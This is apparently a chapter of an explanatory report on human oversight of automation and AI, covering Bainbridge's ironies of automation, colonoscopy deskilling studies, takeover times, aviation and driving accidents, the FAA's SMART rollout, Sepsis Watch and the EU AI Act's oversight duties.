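### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge also gave the classic explanation of why handoffs go badly. Set out in steps, her argument is roughly this:

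1. Engineers automate the cases they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave the operator the rest.
2. To handle the rest, she needs manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. She gains and keeps these mainly by running the process herself.
4. Once a machine handles the routine cases, she rarely runs it.
5. Therefore she is least ready to take over when the work is hardest.

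Engineers often leave people whatever tasks they could not automate, which Bainbridge thought could be an arbitrary collection with little support. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four pilots. One described a similar problem, calling flight automation "a dream" when everything goes to plan but saying that it sometimes "doesn't keep up" when plans change.

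Bainbridge accepted, however, that a failure which develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, needs an automatic response. Automation can also help a person deal with an emergency. She cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they did not also have to fly by hand. They reported planning less in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft.

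The need for skill is clearest in manual control. When experienced operators move an industrial process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An operator whose skill has faded may cause the same swings and be unable to tell whether they come from her own actions or a fault in the plant. She also needs to know what the process has been doing, and Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over at once has much less information to act on.

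Operators have trouble staying attentive when they watch a process instead of running it. According to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

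The four pilots interviewed disagreed that monitoring was difficult, and some found the question irritating. They explained that their instruments mark the normal range, so a pilot can see at a glance that a value is in the green without interpreting it. But Zhang and colleagues advise caution about these answers because of extensive research on complacency. The pilots' confidence comes from flights where monitoring mattered less, since none of them had experienced a highly critical incident.

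The weakest premise is that automation leaves the operator with little practice. The British rail signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed often made small interventions, so most regularly practised part of the task. Bainbridge noted that operators also get practice in plants with frequent alarms, and concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most operator training.

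Control room staff may not notice a loss of skill for years, because the first people to supervise the AI learned the work by hand. Their successors may never learn it that way. Hiring unskilled monitors would not solve the problem. *The ironies of human factors*, in its account of Bainbridge, observes that they would not know what to look for.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study of Polish doctors tested whether performance without AI declines after people start using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

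*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and was on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the AI. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

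The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3 percent. Comparing examinations only within the later period would therefore suggest that AI raised detection by about 3 points, even though the rate with AI was no higher than the doctors' original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

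The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the increase in workload might explain the result. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. The later patients were also slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest.

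It is also unclear how much the decline would harm patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but the study was too small to rule out a modest change in such a rare finding.

If AI did cause the decline, a change of habit is a more plausible main explanation than lack of practice. The doctors still performed almost half of their examinations without AI in the later period, and skills built over decades are unlikely to fade within three months. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when an AI reliably takes over part of their work, for example from spotting growths to exposing the whole bowel surface. This may work well with the AI on but leave a gap when it is off. Another letter cites an experiment in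 which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating".

A Norwegian trial then tested whether doctors' performance stays lower after they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

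| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

After AI was removed, neither Norwegian group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of performance may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still alternating between examinations with and without AI, so the studies are compatible.

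The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit would mean a fall from their starting rate of 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the drop in Poland. Among the inexperienced doctors, another year or more of experience could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven each performed about 20 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The trial also did not count very small polyps.

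Other evidence is sparse. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year observational study in which detection without AI did not decline, and *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. AI may reduce performance on days when it is switched off, but evidence of a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is weak so far.

### The time a handoff takes

Even a skilled operator needs time to notice that something is wrong, rebuild her understanding of the situation, decide what to do, and act. The handoff can succeed only if she completes these steps before the damage occurs. The table gives an invented time budget for a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour).

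| Step | What the driver does | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears a warning and looks up | 1 s | 30 m |
| Rebuild the picture | Finds the stopped lorry ahead and the cars alongside | 3.5 s | 105 m |
| Decide | Chooses to brake instead of changing lanes | 1 s | 30 m |
| Act | Moves her foot to the pedal and starts to brake | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Total | | 7 s | 210 m |

If the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 64 metres to stop, or 274 in total. If the warning comes 250 metres before the lorry, the car will hit it at about 66 kilometres per hour.

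Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, in which time a car at 108 km/h travels 81 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

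These times are not directly comparable to the seven-second budget, because experimenters usually stop the clock when the driver first brakes, steers or switches off the automation, and she may do so before she understands the situation. Drivers can take much longer when the handoff is not urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reported times of about 2 to 26 seconds among 26 drivers in a simulator. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 780 metres in 26 seconds. Designers therefore need to plan for slow drivers rather than the average one. If 5 percent of drivers need more than seven seconds, a seven-second warning is too short in about 50 of every 1,000 handoffs.

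### Two aircraft and a driver-assistance system

Air France flight 447 shows that a crew can notice a handoff immediately and still fail to understand the situation. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly the plane manually.

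According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

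The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, but the stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured airspeed became very low, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. More practice might have helped the crew fly the aircraft, but it would not have corrected the warning.

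The Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed that the designers had expected too much of the pilots. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS originally used only one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

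Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly with an existing procedure. The assumed response time was four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of MCAS had not reproduced the combination of alerts that a faulty sensor could cause. The Lion Air pilots also had no description of MCAS in their manuals, and nothing told them during the handoff that MCAS was the problem.

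The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew on the same aircraft, with an additional pilot in the cockpit, recovered from the fault by switching off the electric motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. One successful recovery does not prove that a handoff is safe, because a different crew may not find the solution in time.

These accidents show how people can respond when automation stops or misbehaves. They provide no evidence about how often a learned model fails, because neither the Airbus autopilot nor MCAS used machine learning. A pilot needs time, practice and clear information whether the machine follows written rules or learned ones. A learned model may make the handoff harder in one respect, because engineers cannot work through its rules to list the failures that operators should practise.

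Driver-assistance systems that use machine learning have had similar problems. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. The agency found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59 it was visible for at least ten.

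Five seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but drivers in those experiments usually receive a warning. If Autopilot does not detect a hazard, the driver has to notice it without one. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. The investigation covered crashes up to August 2023, so it does not describe newer software. It also did not count successful takeovers, so it cannot show how often such handoffs fail.

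### Supervising only much worse or much better machines

Some researchers conclude that, in high-stakes work, people should supervise a machine only if it is clearly worse or clearly better than they are. People stay alert with a clearly worse machine because they expect errors, and their inattention to a clearly better one does little harm because it almost never fails. A machine is dangerous when it works well enough for people to stop checking it but still makes errors that matter.

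Suppose an operator makes 300 errors in 10,000 switching decisions when working alone, and catches fewer of a machine's errors as the machine improves.

| Machine | Errors it makes | Share she catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worse than she is | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Somewhat better | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| Better still | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| Almost perfect | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Replacing the worst machine with a somewhat better one increases the number of errors from 100 to 120, as these researchers would predict. But the next machine reduces it to 80, even though the operator catches only one error in five. A machine in the middle range can therefore be safer than a clearly worse one if machine errors decrease faster than the operator's attention does.

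The rule is also hard to apply over time. A tool that starts out clearly worse than the operator may gradually move into the dangerous range as engineers improve it. Very reliable tools make handoffs rarer, but their reliability doesn't prepare people for the handoffs that remain. Airline autopilots rarely disconnect unexpectedly at cruising altitude, but the crew of flight 447 still had to fly when theirs did. The rule is a useful warning against assuming that a human supervisor will catch a good machine's errors, but total harm is a better basis for choosing a machine than the gap between its performance and a human's.

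### Ways to make handoffs safer

Manual practice is the most direct remedy for loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work or simulation with the AI off, and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. The separate records are especially useful because a hospital that measures only results with AI won't notice that its doctors are getting worse at working without it.

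The Polish results suggest that turning off the AI is not enough to maintain doctors' skills, since their detection rate fell even though they had many days without it. Practice may also need to include feedback on what they missed. Practicing without the AI can harm patients if the doctor misses something the AI would have found, which is a good reason to do some of the practice on recorded or simulated cases.

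Routine practice doesn't prepare people for rare emergencies either. A grid operator who makes one ordinary load forecast by hand each shift may not know what to do in a heat wave. Simulators can include rare faults that engineers know about, but not ones that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The pilots in the interviews also valued being able to depart from a checklist that did not fit the situation.

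Earlier warnings give the operator more time, but they usually cause more false alarms because they are based on weaker evidence. The best warnings also help her regain her understanding of what the system is doing. An alert that names the two conflicting meters and shows how the load has changed over the last hour gives her much more information than one that reads "take over."

Some experimental evidence supports giving people the context first. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports an experiment in which online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry before they assessed a landing plan and received the AI's advice. They made better judgements than those who did not see it, and were better at recognising when the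 AI was wrong. But the participants had no time limit and were not taking over a task from the AI, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping operators informed throughout a shift than for showing them a lot of information in an emergency.

Rotation has two forms. People can take turns monitoring, so that nobody watches the screen for too long, or the person and the machine can take turns doing the task, which keeps the person in practice. Both add planned handoffs. If an operator needs 20 minutes to understand the state of the grid and changes roles every 30 minutes, she spends two-thirds of each turn catching up. Two-hour turns reduce this to one-sixth, but two hours is too long to watch a screen where little happens. Alternating between monitoring and active work within a turn may be a better compromise, provided the other work doesn't distract her from the grid.

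Some organisations might also insert artificial faults to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warned against increasing the computer's failure rate for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Faults in a simulator avoid this problem, but the operators know they are being tested.

The remaining option is a safe state the machine can reach without human help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. For failures too fast for people to handle, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Between these extremes, operators can use well-practised emergency responses to gain time to think.

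Whether a safe state exists depends on the task. A system that processes insurance claims can leave a difficult claim for a person to decide the next day. A car can stop, although stopping in a motorway lane may cause an accident. A grid can disconnect some customers to protect its lines, but this may endanger a customer who depends on an electric medical device. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the automation or the crew has to keep flying it. Even where a safe state exists, the machine will enter it only if something detects the failure. Silent failures therefore require independent checks, such as a second meter to reveal when the first has frozen.

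## Who relies on whom once an AI joins the work

A second meter can show that the first has frozen, but only if a technician calibrated the second one properly and an engineer gave it a separate power supply. A grid operator who acts on its reading relies on both people, though she may never have met either. Trust in a complex system forms a network like this. Operators rely on colleagues, on the training and licensing that qualified those colleagues, on tools, and on the engineers who built and approved the tools.

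An AI can change what people in this network rely on, even if they never use it themselves. Suppose the grid operator phones the neighbouring control room every afternoon to say how much power will flow across the boundary. Her colleague there has learned over the years that she is careful, and he plans the evening's operations around her figure. When she starts reading out a model's forecast instead of her own, he still relies on her, but now he also relies on a model he has never used. Unless she tells him, he has no reason to be more careful on the very hot evenings when the model forecasts poorly.

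### Three kinds of trust in two operations rooms

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) is an ethnographic study of such a network among air traffic controllers in two UK operations rooms. The researchers watched controllers at work and used interviews with controllers to test their understanding of what they saw. The study is connected with Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are researching AI agents for air traffic control.

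Each controller either handles the aircraft in one sector of airspace or works as a planner, who arranges how aircraft will cross between neighbouring sectors. Controllers must qualify separately for each sector. They work in watches, groups that regularly share shifts, which gives them time to learn how their colleagues work.

Procter and Rouncefield found three kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is the trust controllers have in one another, and they adjust it continuously. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that get aircraft through a sector faster and with less fuel. With a newcomer, they state their intentions more explicitly and work more formally. Institutional trust provides a minimum even with a newcomer, because controllers know that any colleague has passed the training and the qualifying checks.

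The third kind is trust in technology. Controllers could not manage today's traffic without tools such as conflict detection, which warns of aircraft that will come too close to each other. The tool uses the clearances, or instructions, that controllers have issued to pilots. A controller who knows this can infer that it may miss a conflict if a pilot departs from a clearance. Controllers also learn from their own and their colleagues' experience which unusual cases need checking. They compare one tool with another, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone.

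An AI agent could take either of two roles in this work. It could control the sector while a controller supervises and intervenes if she thinks its action is inappropriate, or it could recommend actions for her to accept or reject while she controls the sector. Either role would make some of the controllers' current methods of checking less effective.

| How controllers check a tool now | What may change with a learned agent |
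|---|---|
| They know from experience which cases need checking | An update can move the weak points, so the watch's shared experience goes out of date |
| They understand how the tool works | The agent has no written rules for them to learn |
| They compare it with other tools | The comparison reveals less if the agent already uses the other tools' data |
| They never rely on tools alone | This is feasible when the agent recommends, but much harder when it controls the sector |

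The agent would also affect controllers who do not work with it directly. Members of a watch notice how busy their colleagues are and time their requests accordingly. A controller who passes aircraft to a sector run by an agent can't tell how busy it is by looking across the room, and must decide whether to coordinate with it informally, as with an old colleague, or strictly by procedure, as with a newcomer. Procter and Rouncefield argue that designers should build interfaces that help controllers adjust their trust in real time, instead of leaving controllers to do all the adapting.

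The regulator would need to adapt too. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification, which is partly a safeguard against loss of skill. If the regulator counted hours spent supervising an agent, a controller could keep her qualification with very little practice, and colleagues who relied on it would have less assurance of her skill.

Procter and Rouncefield's short paper does not report how many controllers they observed or how often each kind of checking occurred, and none of the controllers was working with an AI agent. The paper is good evidence of how trust works in these control rooms now, and it suggests questions to ask when an AI is introduced.

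### An AI tool for planning American air traffic

In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to the software company Air Space Intelligence. The contract included Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a tool that combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend different routes or departure times. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses machine learning to make predictions and is not generative AI.

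SMART is a "planning layer" beside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet the FAA issued before the launch. SMART does not direct aircraft. Its users are traffic managers, who look after the overall flow of traffic, as the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, explained in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

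A recommendation passes through several hands. The aviation news site AVweb describes how FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local management decides whether to use them. Airlines can then accept or decline the new routes too, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The main links in the network, before and after, are roughly these:

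| Who | Relied before on | Now also relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Command center | Older traffic-flow software and reports from facilities | SMART and the specialists who screen its output |
| Local traffic manager | The command center, weather forecasts and local knowledge | The specialists' judgement of SMART's forecasts |
| Controller | Traffic managers, to keep her sector from getting too busy | SMART, through the managers' decisions |
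| Airline dispatcher | The airline's own planning data and the FAA's restrictions | Routes that SMART generated |
| FAA leadership | The engineers of the older software | Air Space Intelligence's engineers and the tests of SMART |

SMART can affect a controller's work even if she never sees its output. If it wrongly predicts that a storm will clear and several flights change course, she has to fit them into her sector. Officials are right to emphasise that controllers still separate the aircraft, which is also why controllers would have to deal with the effects of a bad forecast.

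Extra layers of review add little safety if the reviewers rely on each other to catch mistakes. Suppose SMART produces 100 bad recommendations, and a specialist, a command center manager and a local manager would each catch half of the bad ones that reach them. If they all check independently, 12 or 13 get through. But if the two managers assume the specialist has already checked, and each catches only one in ten, about 40 get through, even though the organisation chart is the same.

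### What the early figures measure

The FAA launched SMART around the three main Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026. It then extended the tool to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November to all 22 centers that manage en-route traffic. By then, according to the agency, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and the average saving per flight was 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel.

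These savings total 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons of fuel over 50 days, from between three and four flights a day. They are small for a tool of this cost, but the rollout was limited at first, so they are weak evidence of what it could save nationally. The average saving per flight is also an estimate, because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. It covers only the flights that changed course, not the others sharing the airspace. If a reroute saves one flight 10 minutes but delays three others by five minutes each, the net effect is a delay of five minutes.

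Another early figure comes from Delta Air Lines, which told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area FAA facilities accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations. This acceptance rate of 86 percent measures reliance, not correctness. Call a recommendation good if it saves time without overloading another sector, and consider two invented cases:

| | Accepted, good | Accepted, bad | Rejected, good | Rejected, bad | Right decisions |
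|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful managers, accurate tool | 50 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 56 of 58 |
| Hurried managers, weaker tool | 36 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 40 of 58 |

The facilities accept 50 recommendations either way. To tell the cases apart, the FAA would need to record what happened after each recommendation, including the rejected ones, and judge each one by some standard other than whether the managers accepted it.

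The 58 recommendations are also an unusual sample because, according to the FAA, specialists screen SMART's suggestions before they reach a facility. Even if the 86 percent figure is correct, it reflects the tool and its screeners together. Delta's count may be right, but the airline wants shorter flights and has praised SMART publicly, so its count is a poor substitute for an independent evaluation. The eight rejections are mildly encouraging because they show that local managers sometimes refuse.

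### The people left out of the design

When SMART was launched, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had not helped design, test or implement the tool, so it could not say how SMART would affect its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who represents a dispatchers' union, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the tool's impact "remains to be seen".

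On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. They wrote that several sources had told them frontline staff heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. Their questions included:

- how the FAA had tested SMART, including in severe weather and with degraded data;
- what training staff had received, and whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union;
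- how much weight controllers and traffic managers should give a recommendation;
- whether they could override it after local leadership had accepted it, and who records such overrides;
- which measures would decide whether the planned 90-day evaluation was a success.

Whether someone can override an approved decision matters most for the network of trust. A local manager may accept a reroute at noon, and a controller may see at two o'clock that it will overload her sector. If she can refuse it, the system has one more check by someone with newer information; otherwise, she has to deal with a reroute that three other people have already approved.

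The lawmakers understood that the 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. It was due to end on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART to every center 40 days before that. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised to "slow roll this", according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (2026). The early expansion doesn't prove that the tool was unready, because an evaluation can produce clear results ahead of schedule, but it gave the people who had asked for the results a good reason to ask again.

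Officials are more reassuring. They say, Davis reports, that SMART went through phased operational testing, employee training and assessments before it left the Washington region, and that a dedicated center reviews its recommendations around the clock. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer said on launch day he had been told controllers received no training before SMART arrived at their airports. Both accounts could be true, depending on who was trained in what, and when. The FAA may have trained staff during the seven weeks after launch. It may also have trained traffic managers and thought it unnecessary to train controllers, who don't operate the tool.

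Some of the criticism was less well aimed. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* (2026) describes a 13 October audit request in which 23 House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually describes chatbots inventing facts. A predictive model can still produce a confident forecast that is badly wrong, but engineers look for such errors in a different way.

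On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Officials at first said they were looking for any link to SMART. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA later ruled out a link because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The explanation is plausible, and it shows that knowing how a tool is connected can settle a question that its accuracy record could not. It does not address what facilities would do if SMART itself failed after they had come to depend on it.

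Two dozen House Democrats raised that question in another letter on 24 November. They wrote that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion, and they cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned its pace. They asked for a reply by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment to reporters and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* (2026).

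### Sepsis Watch at Duke

An earlier hospital project took the opposite approach to its staff. In November 2018 the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that uses the hospital's records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors can treat if they catch it early. *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes the project.

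Clinicians could not see why the model gave a particular score, so the developers tried to earn their trust in other ways. Doctors and nurses helped define the problem, including what should count as sepsis, and the developers tested the model on the hospital's own patients. They also gave clinicians a one-page label describing the model's purpose, performance and limits. After the launch, they met staff regularly to hear what was going wrong.

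In the workflow, a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team watched the model's scores, reviewed the records of high-risk patients, and phoned the emergency doctor responsible, who decided whether to treat. The doctor did not have to trust the model much, because an experienced nurse had already reviewed the case. Trust in the nurse partly replaced the explanation that the doctor would otherwise have needed from the model.

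This arrangement created new work for the nurses. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins's study of the project for the research institute Data & Society, describes how they had to judge when to interrupt a busy doctor and how to raise the subject without seeming to give orders. They also had to fit the calls into a hierarchy in which doctors usually direct nurses. The model's developers had not designed this work in detail, but Elish and Watkins argue that the tool could not have functioned without it.

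Sepsis Watch stayed in use after the pilot, and Duke extended it to its other hospitals. In 2025 Valan and colleagues published a test of the model on emergency patients at Summa Health, a hospital group in Ohio, where it also distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients well. The test assessed the model's predictions, but it is harder to tell whether the program as a whole helps patients live longer, because a comparison of deaths before and after a launch also reflects every other improvement in care.

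The Duke project shows that clinicians will use a model whose reasoning they cannot see. It does not show that they trusted the model because they helped design it, since there was no comparison group of clinicians who took no part in the design, and several of the people who wrote about the project had built it. Participation may also raise people's trust in a tool without making the tool more trustworthy, because they may think well of it simply for having helped to make it.

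The better reason to involve operators is that they know things the engineers need. A nurse can tell them that a doctor will ignore a fifth call in one evening, and a controller that a reroute which looks empty on the map crosses a sector short of staff on Fridays. This knowledge improves the tool whether or not being consulted improves anyone's attitude. But consulting people takes time, and those whose jobs are at stake may defend their present tasks. A national system with 22 centers can't consult everyone the way a single emergency department can, but it could have included the controllers' union.

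### The person with the final say

Officials and executives answered most worries about SMART by pointing out that people decide. "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge," Buckendorf said of traffic managers. The argument behind such statements is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for a decision if they have the authority to make it, know enough to judge it, have time to judge it, and are free to refuse.
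2. The person with the final say over an AI's recommendation meets all four conditions.
3. Therefore that person is responsible for the result.

Most people would accept the general principle. Whether a particular person meets the conditions depends on the facts, which can differ for each condition.

According to the FAA, local managers have authority over SMART's recommendations. A controller has authority over the separation of aircraft, but not clearly over a reroute that her manager has accepted. "Humans make decisions" describes both the manager and the controller, so it doesn't establish which of them would be responsible for an overloaded sector. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (2026) reports that the lawmakers want to know how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to an incident.

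The condition of knowledge requires a manager to know when the AI's calculation is likely to be wrong. She does not have to repeat the calculation, which nobody could do with 200 streams of data. The British controllers learned when to doubt their conflict detection tool through training, experience and talk within the watch. A manager who first heard of SMART a few days before it arrived would have had none of this knowledge.

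The time available to check a recommendation depends on the task and the workload. SMART plans hours ahead, so managers have a much better chance to check its recommendations than an operator who has ten seconds to veto a switching operation. Even so, if one manager received 58 recommendations during an eight-hour shift, she would have about eight minutes for each if she did nothing else. If a proper check took 20 minutes, she could check at most 24 and would have to take the other 34 on trust.

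How free people are to refuse a recommendation depends partly on the effort and consequences of refusing. Suppose a manager can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, and her superiors count the rejections. She is formally free to refuse, but on a busy day she will do so only when she is sure. Fear of retaliation would have a similar effect. The reports of retaliation that lawmakers cited are unconfirmed, and they concern employees who questioned the pace of the rollout, not individual recommendations. But staff who believe the reports may be slower to object to anything.

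When one of these conditions is missing, the person with the final say may take the blame without having had real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who also worked on the Sepsis Watch study, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

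One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close. The operators thought it was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts emphasised their mistake, although the panel had misled them. Another is Air France flight 447, whose pilots had little training in what the automation suddenly required of them.

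A later case is harder to judge. In March 2018 a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring an automated system. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

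Vasquez was at fault, because she had the authority to brake and would have had more time to do so if she had been watching the road. Elish's concept is consistent with this, and it helps explain why the person nearest the machine was the only one to face criminal charges, although the safety board also blamed the company. A court or an employer can hold an operator responsible for her part without excusing those who designed her job.

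Operators could use the four conditions as an excuse if people first discuss them after an accident. A careless manager could always claim that she had too little time. This risk mostly disappears if the organisation has to establish the conditions beforehand, for example by measuring how long a check takes and how many recommendations arrive in an hour. If it then gives the manager 58 recommendations and time to check only 24, the person who set that workload is responsible for the other 34.

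A final human decision can also improve safety, even where it doesn't settle who is responsible. A manager who lacks the time to check everything may still notice that a reroute leads towards a closed runway. But organisations are wrong to cite this benefit as proof that the person checking is answerable for whatever they miss.

### The European rules on human oversight

The European Union has written versions of these conditions into its AI Act. The Act imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them at work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to suitable people and to monitor the system in use.

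| Condition | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | None directly | Give overseers the necessary authority |
| Knowledge | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Time | None stated | None stated, though overseers must have "the necessary support" |
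| Freedom to refuse | Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system | None stated separately from authority |

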